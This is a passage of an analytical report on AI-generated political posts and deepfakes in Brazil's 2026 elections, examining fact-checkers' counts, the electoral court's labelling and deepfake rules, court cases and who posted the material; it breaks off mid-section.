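Forgers need far less material than they once did. Traditional face replacement could require hundreds or thousands of pictures and long training for each new target. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. A single posted video of a candidate speaking contains enough audio for such a system.

In Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, candidates' ads on Meta's platforms used AI mainly for campaign songs, according to the fact-checker Aos Fatos, cited by Data Privacy Brasil. Songs suited the tools of the time because they did not need convincing visuals. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates video with matching speech and background sound from a written description. Users no longer had to clone a voice, make a face and synchronise the two in separate programs.

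Prices also fell. In September 2025 Google cut the price developers pay for Veo 3 from 75 to 40 US cents per second, or $3.20 for an eight-second clip. A network would pay $3,200 for 1,000 such clips, not counting failed attempts. Free trials and cheaper programs could reduce the bill.

Low costs help explain why an account owner would make video after video without knowing whether any would spread. They also make deletion less effective, because the owner can keep the character's pictures and start again under another name, as Cristiano did with Dona Maria.

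The technology still makes mistakes. Objects may change shape between frames, lettering on signs may turn into nonsense, and a person may look slightly different after a cut. But each attempt costs a few dollars, so a creator can make several and publish only the most convincing one.

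## Whether AI posts increased between the rounds and since earlier elections

Lupa's total rose from 282 AI posts in late August to 2,563 in the final report. The total is cumulative, so it could rise even if fewer AI posts appeared each day. The figures are consistent with daily posts nearly tripling from the first round to the runoff or falling by about a third, depending on how many of the later additions were old posts that Lupa had not examined earlier. There is stronger evidence that AI fakes became more common after 2024.

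### The running total

The Rio Times took its figure of 1,423 on 24 October from VigIA's live tracker. With the two interim releases and the final report, this gives four readings.

| Reading | Total AI posts | Added since the last reading | Days | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 282 | 282 | 11 | 26 |
| 28 September | 920 | 638 | 33 | 19 |
| 24 October | 1,423 | 503 | 26 | 19 |
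| Final report, November | 2,563 | 1,140 | unclear | unclear |

Lupa's total grew by 19 posts a day both in the month before 28 September and from then until 24 October. The second period covered the end of the first-round campaign, the vote and almost the whole runoff campaign. People are unlikely to have posted AI material at the same pace throughout. The number of posts a small team can examine each day is more likely to stay level, so the tracker may have measured Lupa's working speed more than activity on social media. The matching figures could also be a coincidence.

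The higher rate in August doesn't contradict this. Agência Brasil reported the August figures on 10 September, so Lupa's staff had up to two extra weeks to examine what they had collected by 26 August.

Lupa's final count was 1,140 posts higher than its reading on 24 October, the day before the runoff. Most of the added posts were probably older ones that Lupa confirmed after the vote. If people had published all of them on 24 and 25 October, the rate would have been 570 a day, about 30 times the earlier rate. Even if Lupa kept collecting until the end of October, it would have needed about 160 a day for a week. Some posts may well date from that week, since Bolsonaro's refusal to concede gave people new material.

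Lupa had time to confirm the 1,140 posts. The Rio Times reported the final results on 27 November, 34 days after the tracker reading, so Lupa would have had to confirm about 34 posts a day. That is faster than before but plausible for a team that no longer had a campaign to follow.

### A rise during the first round

Lupa also reported how many suspicious posts its staff had logged, which does not depend on how fast they examined them. According to Correio do Brasil, they logged 314 in the first 11 days, or about 29 a day. Bezerra reported that they had logged 1,941 by 28 September, so they added 1,627 in the next 33 days, or about 49 a day.

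That is a rise of about 70% within the first round. It is probably partly due to the campaign gathering pace before the vote. It may also be partly because the researchers were just starting in August and may not yet have known which accounts to watch. A similar figure for 25 October would be the best available test of whether the runoff brought more AI posts, but the tracker figure and the final total include only confirmed posts.

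### Publication dates and examination dates

Suppose someone published a deepfake on 20 September and Lupa confirmed it on 10 November. By publication date, it belongs to the first round. But if Lupa counted everything it confirmed after the first round as runoff material, the deepfake would add to the runoff figure, and the delay in confirming it would look like an increase in AI posts.

The interim releases do not make clear whether Lupa dated posts by when they were published or when it examined them. Correio do Brasil describes the August posts as collected between 16 and 26 August. For September, the subtitle of Bezerra's article refers to deepfakes published between 16 August and 28 September, while the main text refers to AI posts examined in that period. The difference is small for these releases, since Lupa could not have examined a post before it was published. It matters much more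 for the final total, for which Lupa's dating method is also unclear.

None of the four readings falls on 4 October, the day of the first-round vote. The closest is 28 September, so a comparison of posts before and after that date counts the last six days of the first round as part of the runoff. Because those days were probably busy, the comparison can show a rise that had more to do with the end of the first round than with the runoff.

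### Two extreme cases

On 28 September, Lupa had not yet examined 969 of the logged posts. Whether the daily rate rose or fell depends on how many of these it later confirmed.

Assume that the final count ends on 25 October. The period up to 28 September then lasts 44 days and the period after it 27 days. Lupa added 1,643 posts to the total after 28 September (2,563 minus 920). If *b* of them came from the backlog, they belong to the earlier period:

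AI posts per day up to 28 September = (920 + *b*) ÷ 44

AI posts per day after 28 September = (1,643 − *b*) ÷ 27

The table shows the result for four values of *b*.

| Backlog posts later confirmed | Per day up to 28 September | Per day after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21 | 61 | nearly triples |
| 485 (50%) | 32 | 43 | up by about a third |
| 668 (69%) | 36 | 36 | none |
| 920 (95%) | 42 | 27 | down by about a third |

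In the first row, Lupa confirmed none of the backlog, so every later addition was a new post. In the last row, staff examined the whole backlog and confirmed 95% of it, the same rate as for the posts they had already examined. Setting the two formulas equal gives the tipping point in the third row. If Lupa confirmed more than about 668 of the 969 waiting posts, the number of AI posts per day fell after 28 September.

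A later end date would make a rise less likely. If Lupa kept counting until 31 October, the later period would last 33 days, and its rate would fall from 61 posts a day to 50 in the first row and from 27 to 22 in the last row.

### Which case is more likely

The first row is hard to believe because it would mean that Lupa either left half of the suspicious posts it had logged by late September out of its final study of the campaign, or examined them and found almost no AI. The large addition after 24 October also suggests that staff were working through old material.

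The adjustment in the last row may be too large. Platforms and users would have deleted some posts before anyone examined them, and Lupa may not have saved a copy of everything it logged. Staff may also have removed duplicates. If they left the most doubtful posts until last, fewer than 95% of those would have turned out to be AI-made.

Lupa could also have ended the project with a second backlog, this one of runoff posts, in which case the formulas would give too low a figure for the later period. A backlog of about 270 posts, for example, would raise the rate in the last row from 27 to 37 a day, still below the earlier period's 42.

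A large rise in the overall daily number looks unlikely, and a fall is at least as plausible as a small rise. This is an inference from four totals. Lupa could answer the question directly by counting the confirmed posts by publication date.

### The runoff had fewer candidates

A fall in the total between the rounds would not mean that the presidential campaign used less AI, because far fewer candidates were still running. Nearly 21,000 people stood for office in the first round, but all the legislative races ended on 4 October. That left only runoffs for president and for governor in states where no one had won outright.

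Of the 920 AI posts confirmed by 28 September, 379 showed Lula and 190 showed Flávio Bolsonaro. Some may have shown both, so at least 351 (38%) showed neither. Many of those presumably promoted candidates whose campaigns had ended by the runoff.

In the case with the steepest fall, the total dropped by about a third, from 42 posts a day to 27. If 62% of the earlier posts and nearly all the later ones showed one of the two presidential candidates, the number about the presidential race hardly changed from 26 a day, and a voter who followed only that race might not have noticed a decline.

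Comparing only posts about Lula and Bolsonaro would be fairer than comparing the two totals, because it would cover the same contest in both rounds. The posts would be divided into those made before and after the first-round vote.

### Why the deepfake share fell

Deepfakes made up 60% of the total on 28 September and nearly 45% in the final report. Subtracting the earlier figures from the final ones gives the make-up of the posts Lupa confirmed after that date. Both the final figures and the result are approximate because the final deepfake share is rounded.

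| | Confirmed by 28 September | Confirmed later | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 554 | about 600 | about 1,150 |
| Other synthetic content | 366 | about 1,040 | about 1,410 |
| All AI posts | 920 | 1,643 | 2,563 |
| Deepfake share | 60% | about 36% | nearly 45% |

The number of deepfakes doubled, but their share fell because other synthetic content almost quadrupled. About 36% of the posts confirmed after 28 September were deepfakes.

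One possible reason the share of deepfakes fell is the order in which staff examined the posts. A fake video of Lula saying something outrageous attracts attention sooner than an AI-made background in a local candidate's advertisement. If staff examined the likely deepfakes first, these would make up a larger share of the 972 posts they had examined by 28 September than of the backlog. The share would then fall as they worked through the backlog, even if the mix of posts online stayed the same.

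The kind of AI content people made may also have changed. The TSE bans deepfakes in campaign material, which gives campaigns a reason to use invented characters instead, such as the street cleaner from the runoff.

A change in classification could also have contributed. The deepfake share would fall if Lupa counted borderline videos, such as those of the invented woman beside Bolsonaro, as other synthetic content. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 60% of the final total had been deepfakes, or about 1,540 posts, Lupa would have had to reclassify roughly 390 of them to reach 1,150.

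The simplest explanation for most of the fall is the order in which posts were examined, since there was certainly a large backlog. That order also makes the 60% figure from September a poor description of the first round, because the figure covers only half of the posts Lupa had logged.

### Did deepfakes rise sharply in the runoff?

The Rio Times states in its summary of the final results that deepfakes rose sharply in the runoff, but it gives no figure. The increase from 554 to about 1,150 does not measure that rise, because a running total would have grown even if deepfakes had become rarer.

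The daily number of deepfakes in the runoff was at most about 2.6 times that in the first round. This upper limit assumes that all of the roughly 600 later deepfakes appeared during the 21 days of the runoff, from 5 to 25 October. That would be 29 a day, compared with 11 a day over the 50 days of the first round. For this to be true, Lupa must have found no new deepfakes in the last six days before the first-round vote and none in the backlog.

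Any deepfakes in the backlog would quickly shrink the rise. Repeating the earlier calculation for deepfakes alone, with 28 September as the dividing line, shows that their daily number fell if the backlog contained more than about 160 of them. That is only about one in six of the 969 waiting posts, whereas 57% of the posts Lupa had already examined were deepfakes.

If Lupa examined the whole backlog, there could have been a sharp rise only if the backlog was very different from the earlier posts. Lupa would have confirmed about 920 backlog posts and 723 newer ones. If 60% of the newer posts were deepfakes, they would make up about 434 of the 600 deepfakes, leaving 166 in the backlog. The daily number of deepfakes would then be about 16 in both periods. For that number to rise, deepfakes would have to make up more than 60% of the newer posts and less than 18% of the backlog. This could have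 happened if staff had already picked out nearly all the deepfakes by 28 September.

The claim of a sharp rise may still be right. Social networks normally show when a post was published, so Lupa could have counted deepfakes by day and seen an increase that doesn't show in the totals. The rise may also have come late in the runoff, for example in the final week, without raising the average for the whole period much. If Lupa instead counted deepfakes by the date it confirmed them, the finding would mostly reflect its own schedule. Lupa has not released a count by publication date, and its published totals neither confirm nor rule out the rise.

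### Comparisons with 2024 and 2025

Other counts cover earlier periods, but most of them counted something different.

| Period | Items counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 municipal elections | fact-checks | 4 of 83 concerned deepfakes |
| 2024 to 2025 | fake content made with AI | up by 308% |
| 1 January–16 August 2026 | AI-made political items | 413 |
| February–June 2026 | viral AI-made political videos and images | at least 40 |
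| 16 August–28 September 2026 | AI posts | 920 |

The four deepfakes from 2024 make up about 5% of the 83 fact-checks. Those fact-checks covered all kinds of claims, including false statements that involved no AI, while VigIA's 45% is a share of AI posts only, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show whether deepfakes became more common. A sound comparison would use the percentage of deepfakes among the fact-checks that the same journalists published during the 2026 campaign.

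The numbers of deepfakes are no easier to compare than the percentages, because fact-checkers choose a few important claims to check, whereas VigIA tried to collect every AI post it could find. If Lupa had run a project like VigIA in 2024, it would certainly have found more than four deepfakes.

The 2024 election was also local, with Brazilians electing mayors and councillors in more than 5,500 municipalities. A deepfake of a small-town mayor might circulate in a few local WhatsApp groups and never reach a national fact-checker. Detectors also perform worse on people with little public footage, so the 2024 figure probably understates the number of deepfakes for both reasons.

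DFRLab and NetLab had such difficulty finding electoral deepfakes in 2024 that their work does not provide a baseline for VigIA. Transparência Eleitoral Brasil's election observation mission collected short TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October 2024. Its initial hypothesis was that campaigns would use AI mostly for humour and satire, with little disinformation. TikTok was at most a minor source in VigIA's early material, so comparing it with even a full count of the mission's videos would mean comparing different platforms as well as different years.

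### The 308% rise

The best evidence of growth comes from Lupa's survey of disinformation, which compares two full years. AI-made fake content rose 308% from 2024 to 2025, which means it slightly more than quadrupled, although Agência Brasil reported that it "more than tripled".

This comparison is more reliable than the others because the same organisation covered both years in one study. The rise is more striking because Brazil held elections in 2024 and none in 2025, and one would expect political fakes to become less common after an election. The rise also fits the timing of Veo 3's release in May 2025.

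Lupa's choices about what to check may account for some of the increase. Fact-checkers became more interested in AI over these years, and a newsroom that looks harder for AI fakes will find more. In an election year, journalists also have less time for other subjects because they have to check debates and campaign claims. These effects could easily inflate the figure, but only a very large change in Lupa's habits could produce a fourfold rise by itself.

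The survey ends in 2025, and VigIA's figures can't be added to it because they also include harmless posts. Lupa could extend the series by repeating the survey for 2026 with the same definitions.

### Before and after the start of the campaign

Balduino reported 413 items from the Observatório's collection, or fewer than two a day. VigIA recorded 21 a day in the first six weeks of the official campaign, more than eleven times as many. But the switch between projects came on the same date that the campaign began, so the effect of the switch cannot be separated from the effect of the campaign.

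Lupa took part in both VigIA and the earlier study with FAAP. The total in the OECD summary for that earlier study works out to about one viral item every four days. To compare the two studies, Lupa would first have to pick out the VigIA posts that met the earlier study's standard for going viral.

AI posts almost certainly increased when the campaign opened, though by how much is unknown. Candidates may not ask for votes before that date, and promotion was the most common purpose in VigIA's September figures.

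### Court cases since 2022

The previous general election, in 2022, is a better match for 2026 than the 2024 municipal elections. No count of AI posts from 2022 is comparable with VigIA's, but court records offer an indirect measure. Spagnuolo (2026) reports in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* that Brazil's electoral courts had received more than 9,500 cases about disinformation and digital campaign material by early October 2026, compared with 3,400 in the same period of 2022.

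This is a sound comparison of how often people went to court. It covers the same stage of the same type of election, and a rise of 2.8 times is too large to dismiss as chance. It is weak evidence about AI, because the cases also include ordinary false claims and disputes over online advertising. The number of cases is also a poor guide to the number of posts, since one deepfake can lead to several cases and one case can cover many posts.

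Campaigns may also have become quicker to sue. The TSE's restrictions of March 2026 gave them new grounds for complaint, so the number of cases could have grown even if the amount of false material had not.

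## What the electoral rules forbid and how they were enforced

Brazilian candidates may use AI in their campaigns if they label it, but they may not use a realistic deepfake to help or harm a candidacy, even with a label. Lupa's totals for deepfakes and unlabelled posts do not measure how many posts were illegal, because the TSE defines a deepfake differently from Lupa and applies these rules only to electoral propaganda.

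The basic text is the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610, de 18 de dezembro de 2019* (2019). The court added most of its AI rules through *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) and tightened them in March 2026 through *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026).

### Who must label AI content

Whoever is responsible for electoral propaganda made or altered with AI must disclose this and name the technology. An audio recording must start with the notice. A still image needs a visible label and a mention in its audio description, and a video needs all three. A printed leaflet needs a notice on every page or side that contains AI material.

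Campaigns do not have to label logos and similar graphics, adjustments that improve picture or sound quality, or customary marketing techniques. The TSE's example of a customary technique is a montage that makes a candidate and supporters appear to have been photographed together. An AI-made crowd is harder to defend as a customary technique because the people in it never existed.

A campaign may also use a chatbot or avatar to talk to voters if it discloses that it is using AI. The chatbot may not pose as the candidate or any other real person.

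The electoral rules did not necessarily require labels on all of the first 920 posts Lupa counted. Ordinary users published about 47% of them, and a voter's joke about the news may not be electoral propaganda. Jornal de Brasília was therefore too broad in describing the labels missing from most of these posts as required.

### What counts as a forbidden deepfake

The TSE bans fabricated or manipulated propaganda that spreads plainly false or misleadingly presented facts, if it could damage the fairness of the election. A separate clause bans deepfakes, even if the person shown or heard has given permission. The 2024 text defines deepfakes as digitally made or altered audio or video that creates, replaces or changes the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidacy.

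The definition does not mention an intention to deceive. A case from the 2024 municipal elections raised the question of whether a deepfake must at least be capable of deceiving someone. Evandro Leitão, the Workers' Party candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, had posted an AI-manipulated video on TikTok. According to the TSE ruling, his lawyers argued that the video was a crude montage and that regional courts required deepfakes to look believable.

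On 8 May 2026 the TSE justices unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal against a fine. The TSE held that altering digital content for electoral purposes was enough to break the rules, even without proof that the result could mislead a voter.

Less than four months later, a majority adopted a test much closer to the one Leitão's lawyers had proposed. The case concerned the July video in which an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro endorsed Flávio at the PL's national convention. Correio Braziliense (2026) noted that the rules did not mention party conventions. Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court and Kassio Nunes Marques, the president of the TSE, took opposite views of the video.

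An alliance of the Workers' Party and two smaller parties asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video. On 1 September the court refused by four votes to three, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). It decided that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording, and that the ban covers only electoral propaganda.

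The PL benefited mainly from the second point. According to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026), the majority treated the video as material for a private event before Flávio Bolsonaro's candidacy was official. The PL had streamed the convention online, but the court held that streaming does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning. The same video in an advertisement after 16 August would probably have been illegal.

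The majority included Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, whom Jair Bolsonaro appointed to the Supreme Court, but also Dias Toffoli, whom Lula appointed.

The legal definition is wider than Lupa's in one respect and narrower in others.

| | Lupa's definition | TSE's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Person shown | real | living, dead or fictional |
| Format | audio, video or still image | audio or video, in the 2024 text |
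| Realism | not required | required since 1 September 2026 |
| Purpose | any | propaganda that helps or harms a candidacy |

Under Lupa's definitions, Dona Maria counts as "other synthetic content", but a realistic video of her in electoral propaganda could be an illegal deepfake, so using an invented character may not get a campaign around the ban. The picture of the invented street cleaner falls outside the 2024 definition of a deepfake because it is a still image, though it would need a label if it counted as propaganda.

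### How the court treats satire

Neither the labelling rule nor the deepfake ban has an exception for satire. The TSE considered this in a case over a video that Lindbergh Farias, a Workers' Party federal deputy, posted on Instagram on 13 June 2026. In the video, AI-made versions of Lula and Farias played football against Flávio Bolsonaro and his allies, and the caption linked Bolsonaro's side to criminal militias. The PL told the court that the video had 30,600 views and that Farias had about 727,000 followers.

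Mendonça, the justice in charge, explained the reasoning in the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). He wrote that satire, sporting metaphors and exaggeration do not by themselves justify intervention, but that the figures looked like real people rather than caricatures and he could find no clear AI label. He added that a playful tone does not remove the risk of confusion, because people often watch short clips out of context and with little attention.

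Mendonça ordered the video's removal within 24 hours, and the full court unanimously upheld the order on 14 August.

Few viewers can have believed that Lula really played this match, but the decision depended on how real the people looked. This standard is strict for satire because AI tools produce realistic faces by default.

Farias could repost the video with a clear label. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques supported the removal but thought the video also broke the deepfake ban, in which case a label would not make it legal. The rest of the court did not settle this point, so it remains uncertain whether realistic, labelled satire is legal when it is electoral propaganda.

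### The ban around election day

The 2026 resolution added a ban on new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or other public figure. From 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote such content, even if it is labeled.

Because polls closed at 5 p.m., the ban started and ended at that hour, running from 1 to 5 October for the first round and from 22 to 26 October for the runoff. An AI-made cartoon of Lula first posted on 24 October would break the ban even if it was labelled, but an AI-made landscape would not.

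The word "new" leaves some doubt about reposts. Someone who shared a September cartoon during the ban could argue that it was old content.

### Four model posts

All four posts below would belong in Lupa's count, but their legal status differs.

| Post | AI label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign shows its candidate as a cartoon superhero | yes | legal, except close to the vote |
| An advertisement shows a candidate in front of an AI-made hospital | no | illegal unless an exemption applies |
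| A candidate posts a realistic video of a rival confessing to a crime | yes or no | illegal |
| An anonymous voter posts an absurd video mocking a candidate | no | depends on the message and the account |

The **superhero** is too unrealistic to be a deepfake under the September ruling, and the campaign has labelled it.

An advertisement that shows an AI-generated hospital needs a label because AI created part of the scene. If the candidate claims to have built the hospital, the advertisement may also break the ban on false facts. A plain graphic background would probably not need a label.

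The **confession** is a deepfake, so a label does not help. The rival's permission wouldn't help either.

The voter's video is the hardest case. The TSE limits what an "identified or identifiable" voter can say only when the speech spreads facts known to be false or offends the honour or image of a candidate or party. Someone using a false name may still be identifiable through the platform's records, but an untraceable account does not have this protection. Brazil's constitution also protects free expression but forbids anonymity. If the video urges people to vote against the candidate, it looks more like propaganda and may need a label.

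Whether a post is labelled therefore doesn't determine whether it is legal. Estimating how many of Lupa's 2,563 posts broke the rules would require a legal judgement on each, including whether it was propaganda, how realistic it looked and when it appeared.

### From complaint to removal

Suppose a campaign finds a deepfake of its candidate on Instagram. The case usually goes through these steps:

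1. **Complaint.** A party, coalition, candidate or electoral prosecutor files a case with the address of the post. Cases about the presidential race go to the TSE, and those about state and congressional races go to regional electoral courts. A voter can report the post to prosecutors or the platform.
2. **Urgent decision.** One judge asks whether the post probably breaks the rules and whether waiting would cause harm. In the Farias case, the video's wide circulation counted as evidence of urgency.
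3. **Removal.** The judge sends the platform an order with a deadline, which was 24 hours for the Farias video. For false claims about the voting system that repeat material the TSE has already ordered removed, the deadline can be shorter.
4. **Review.** At the TSE, the seven justices decide whether to uphold the urgent order.
5. **Final judgement.** The court decides whether the post was illegal and whether to impose a fine.

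Judges may also act against irregular propaganda without waiting for a complaint.

This procedure is fast partly because it does not allow expert examinations or complex technical evidence. The complainant has to bring proof at the start, which is difficult if only a specialist can tell that a video is fake. The 2026 resolution therefore lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the accused when the manipulation would be excessively hard for the complainant to prove. The accused must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and prove that the information is true. Courts may also sign agreements with universities for expert help.

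Reversing the burden of proof is reasonable for a campaign, which should have its original files, but harsher on a voter who shared a clip without knowing how it was made.

### When platforms are liable

Platforms must remove unlabelled AI propaganda and forbidden deepfakes on their own initiative. A platform that does not do so immediately during the election period shares civil and administrative liability with the person who posted the material. The rule does not define "immediately" as a number of hours.

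The 2024 rule covered AI material that broke the labelling rules. In 2026 the TSE extended it to all AI content that the resolution forbids. The TSE also added a requirement that once a platform knows a court has ordered a post's removal, it must take down identical or nearly identical posts without a new order.

Platforms must give candidates and parties a dedicated way to report violations. Those that sell political advertising must provide a field where advertisers declare any use of AI. They must also prepare a plan showing how they will comply with each rule.

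The 2026 resolution added duties concerning violence against women in politics. Platforms must remove content that constitutes such violence, and companies that offer AI tools may not let users create sexual images of candidates. For a dissertation at the University of Brasília, Ingrid Borges de Azevedo had examined 101 regional court rulings on deepfakes from the 2024 municipal elections, looking at the targets, parties and content involved and the reasons judges gave for calling something a deepfake. The dissertation concluded that deepfakes can also be a form of gender-based political violence.

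### Fines, loss of office and the crime

Even after a deepfake or false material is removed, a judge can fine the person who posted it R$5,000 to R$30,000 under Brazil's election law. The maximum is a serious sum for a private citizen, but a presidential campaign could easily afford it. *Atualização em Direito Eleitoral com foco nas Eleições de 2026*, a training presentation by the regional electoral court in Mato Grosso (TRE-MT), includes a case in which the maximum fine for a false video was upheld on appeal.

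The 2024 resolution does not mention this fine for a missing label alone. The post is usually removed, and anyone who disobeys a removal order faces daily fines.

A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the candidacy or, after winning, the office. This penalty requires a separate case for abuse of power or misuse of the media, in which judges weigh how serious the conduct was, although the wording of the 2024 resolution makes it sound automatic. A second TSE (2026) resolution always treats illegal AI content as misuse of the media, but treats it as abuse of political and economic power only in some circumstances. A candidate is therefore unlikely to lose office over one deepfake that few people saw, but might over a coordinated campaign of them.

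Article 323 of the Electoral Code makes it a crime to spread, in propaganda or during the campaign, claims about parties or candidates that the person knows to be false and that could influence voters. The basic penalty is two months to a year of detention or a fine, and the same penalties apply to anyone who produces, offers or sells false videos about parties or candidates. Prosecutors have to pursue these offences in criminal proceedings.

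The crime requires proof that the accused knew a claim was false, but the deepfake ban does not. If a popular singer lets a campaign clone their voice for a sincere endorsement, and the result sounds like a real recording, the advertisement breaks the deepfake ban even though neither the singer nor the campaign has knowingly spread a false fact about a candidate.

### Complaints and sanctions in 2026

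According to Spagnuolo, the 9,571 cases about disinformation and digital propaganda that electoral courts had received by 1 October made up 11.4% of all their cases in this election, up from 4.1% in 2022. These percentages imply a total of about 84,000 cases in 2026 and 83,000 in 2022, so the increase came almost entirely from a shift towards complaints about online material, with little growth in the overall caseload.

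Cases at the TSE alone had reached a record 804 by 22 October, three days before the runoff, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). This total also includes cases that don't involve AI, and neither figure is a count of removals.

Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reports that the court's ruling on the Bolsonaro video could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about false endorsements and invented opinion polls. Lupa had confirmed 554 deepfakes by the end of September. The two groups only partly overlap, but the difference in size suggests that most deepfakes never led to a case at the TSE.

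The largest dispute with a platform came during the runoff. Lula's coalition accused Facebook's Brazilian company of limiting the reach of its posts and neglecting its duties on AI labels, inauthentic accounts and advertising. The TSE issued 17 urgent orders, in force until the end of the runoff, with daily fines for non-compliance. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze later found in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) that the company had complied only partly and late, and supported a fine.

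Bellizze also rejected the idea that the end of the runoff made the case pointless. If it did, a platform could avoid a penalty by delaying until election day. But a fine imposed after the election can't restore any reach a campaign lost while voters were still deciding.

The outcomes did not consistently favor one party. Leitão and Farias, both of the Workers' Party, lost their cases, while the PL avoided punishment for its convention video. But the Workers' Party succeeded in its complaint about the Dona Maria accounts. No candidate lost the right to run or an elected office in these disputes.

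### Objections to the rules

The most basic objection is that judges are deciding which political speech voters may see. Mendonça answered it in the Farias ruling by limiting the order to one video and any equivalent post by Farias. He refused the PL's requests for automatic blocking and for removal across all of Meta's platforms because they could also restrict legitimate criticism and journalism about the dispute.

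Mendonça also distinguished opinion from factual accusation. Saying that a candidate tolerates organised crime may be protected criticism, but saying that the candidate took money from a criminal group is a claim about a specific event and needs some basis in fact.

This answers the objection better for court orders than for removals by platforms. A company that leaves up an illegal deepfake risks liability, so it has a reason to also delete satire that might be illegal. The 2026 resolution lets people whose posts were removed ask a court to restore them, but they have to show that the posts were legal, and many won't bother during a short campaign.

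Electoral law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes also object to the definitions, arguing in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar material inconsistently. They consider the distinction between deepfakes and other AI content outdated, because deepfakes once required an existing video to alter, but AI can now generate an equivalent scene without one.

The 2024 text is inconsistent. A labelled AI photograph of a candidate at an invented meeting can be legal, while a three-second video of the same scene is a deepfake. The September ruling helps by excluding obvious cartoons, but judges still have to decide when other content is too realistic. In August the TSE found that a depiction of a football match between politicians was realistic enough to need a label.

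*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a technical note by three civil society groups (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), describes the 2026 changes as a combination of important advances and problematic points.

Enforcement can also come too late to matter. The full court upheld the removal of the Farias video two months after it went up in June, though Mendonça had ordered the removal earlier. The TSE rejected Leitão's appeal about a year and a half after the municipal election, when he had already been mayor of Fortaleza for more than a year. The TSE's main remedy is the new rule on copies, which means a campaign no longer needs a separate order for every repost, but the rule does not cover new videos from someone like Dona Maria's creator.

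Fernando Neisser, a professor of electoral law at FGV São Paulo, told The Rio Times that the court expects too much of platforms. Neisser argued that if users, courts and even the Federal Police struggle to identify a fake, Instagram cannot reliably do so either. Neisser wanted the companies that build AI generators to have duties such as adding watermarks. The TSE did prohibit AI providers' systems from recommending candidates or expressing a preference between them, even if a user asks, but these rules do not help anyone recognise a deepfake.

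The TSE's propaganda rules don't apply to messages that individuals send by consent, in private or in restricted groups. These messages would be hard to police without reading people's conversations. But a cloned voice message can reach thousands of voters as people forward it from one family WhatsApp group to the next, even though each forward is a private message.

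## Who posted the AI content and how much of it was labelled

Official accounts published about a quarter of the AI posts Lupa had confirmed by 28 September, but only 5% of the deepfakes. They labelled their AI material about twice as often as other accounts did. Ordinary users and unidentified accounts published nearly all the deepfakes, and more than half of the deepfakes had no label.

### The split by author

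Ordinary users published 47% of the 920 posts, unknown profiles 27% and official accounts 24.5%, according to Bezerra. The remaining 1.5%, or about 14 posts, may reflect rounding or belong to another group, such as news outlets. These shares cover only the first round, and official accounts may have posted a smaller share in the runoff, when most candidates were no longer running.

Bezerra also reports how many deepfakes and unlabelled posts came from candidates and parties. Combined with the split by author, these numbers show how official accounts compare with all others.

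| | Official accounts | All other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts | about 225 | about 695 | 920 |
| Deepfakes | 29 (13%) | 525 (76%) | 554 (60%) |
| Other synthetic content | about 196 | about 170 | 366 |
| Posts without an AI label | 75 (33%) | 474 (68%) | 549 (60%) |

Campaigns and their supporters used AI differently. About one in eight AI posts on official accounts was a deepfake, compared with three in four elsewhere. Official accounts published more than half of the AI content that wasn't deepfakes. The TSE's deepfake ban is a likely reason, since candidates who break it risk losing office and courts can easily trace posts on official accounts.

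The comparison assumes that "official accounts" means the same thing in each figure. Bezerra attributes the 24.5% to the official accounts of candidacies, but the 29 deepfakes and 75 unlabelled posts to candidates or parties. If the 24.5% excluded party accounts, and those accounts published the 14 unexplained posts, the unlabelled share for official accounts would be 31% instead of 33%. The gap in labelling would disappear only if candidates and parties had published about 126 AI posts, far fewer than 225.

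Bezerra does not report how many deepfakes lacked a label, but the table gives a range. Unofficial accounts published 474 unlabelled posts but only about 170 items of synthetic content other than deepfakes. Even if all 170 were unlabelled, the other 304 unlabelled posts must have been deepfakes, which is 55% of the 554 deepfakes counted. The share could be as high as 91% if all the deepfakes from official accounts and 474 of the others were unlabelled.

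### Ordinary users, unidentified accounts and campaigns

Official accounts are the easiest to identify because Brazilian candidates and parties must give the electoral courts the addresses of their websites and social media accounts. Researchers can check an account against that list.

There is no such list for ordinary users. Bezerra doesn't explain how Lupa distinguished ordinary users from unknown profiles. A profile with a common name and a photo of a face may belong to a real voter or a paid campaign worker, or the person may not exist. The AI-made women that BBC News Brasil found had names and faces, but reporters could not identify the profiles' owners. Dona Maria is also hard to classify, because the character is invented but her creator is publicly known.

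Anonymous users published most of the misleading or unlabelled items in the Observatório's collection, according to Balduino, whereas ordinary users were the largest group in Lupa's. The two projects may have found different material or classified similar accounts differently.

The official share is best read as a minimum for the campaigns' involvement, because a campaign can make a video and give it to a friendly influencer, or run an account that looks like a voter's. If campaigns secretly ran every unknown profile in Lupa's collection, their share would rise from 24.5% to 51.5%. That is very unlikely, since many people make political videos out of conviction or for money, but Lupa's categories cannot rule out a smaller hidden share.

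Farrugia, who was responsible for Lupa's report, saw the large number of ordinary users as making enforcement difficult, because it is hard to find the people behind anonymous accounts and avatars. The difficulty is particularly great for deepfakes, since removing every one posted by official accounts would have left 525 of the 554 online.

### The unlabelled share over time

The unlabelled share was 60% on 28 September, 54% on 24 October and 57% in the final report. The total is cumulative, so the share among newly confirmed posts can be calculated from the differences between successive counts.

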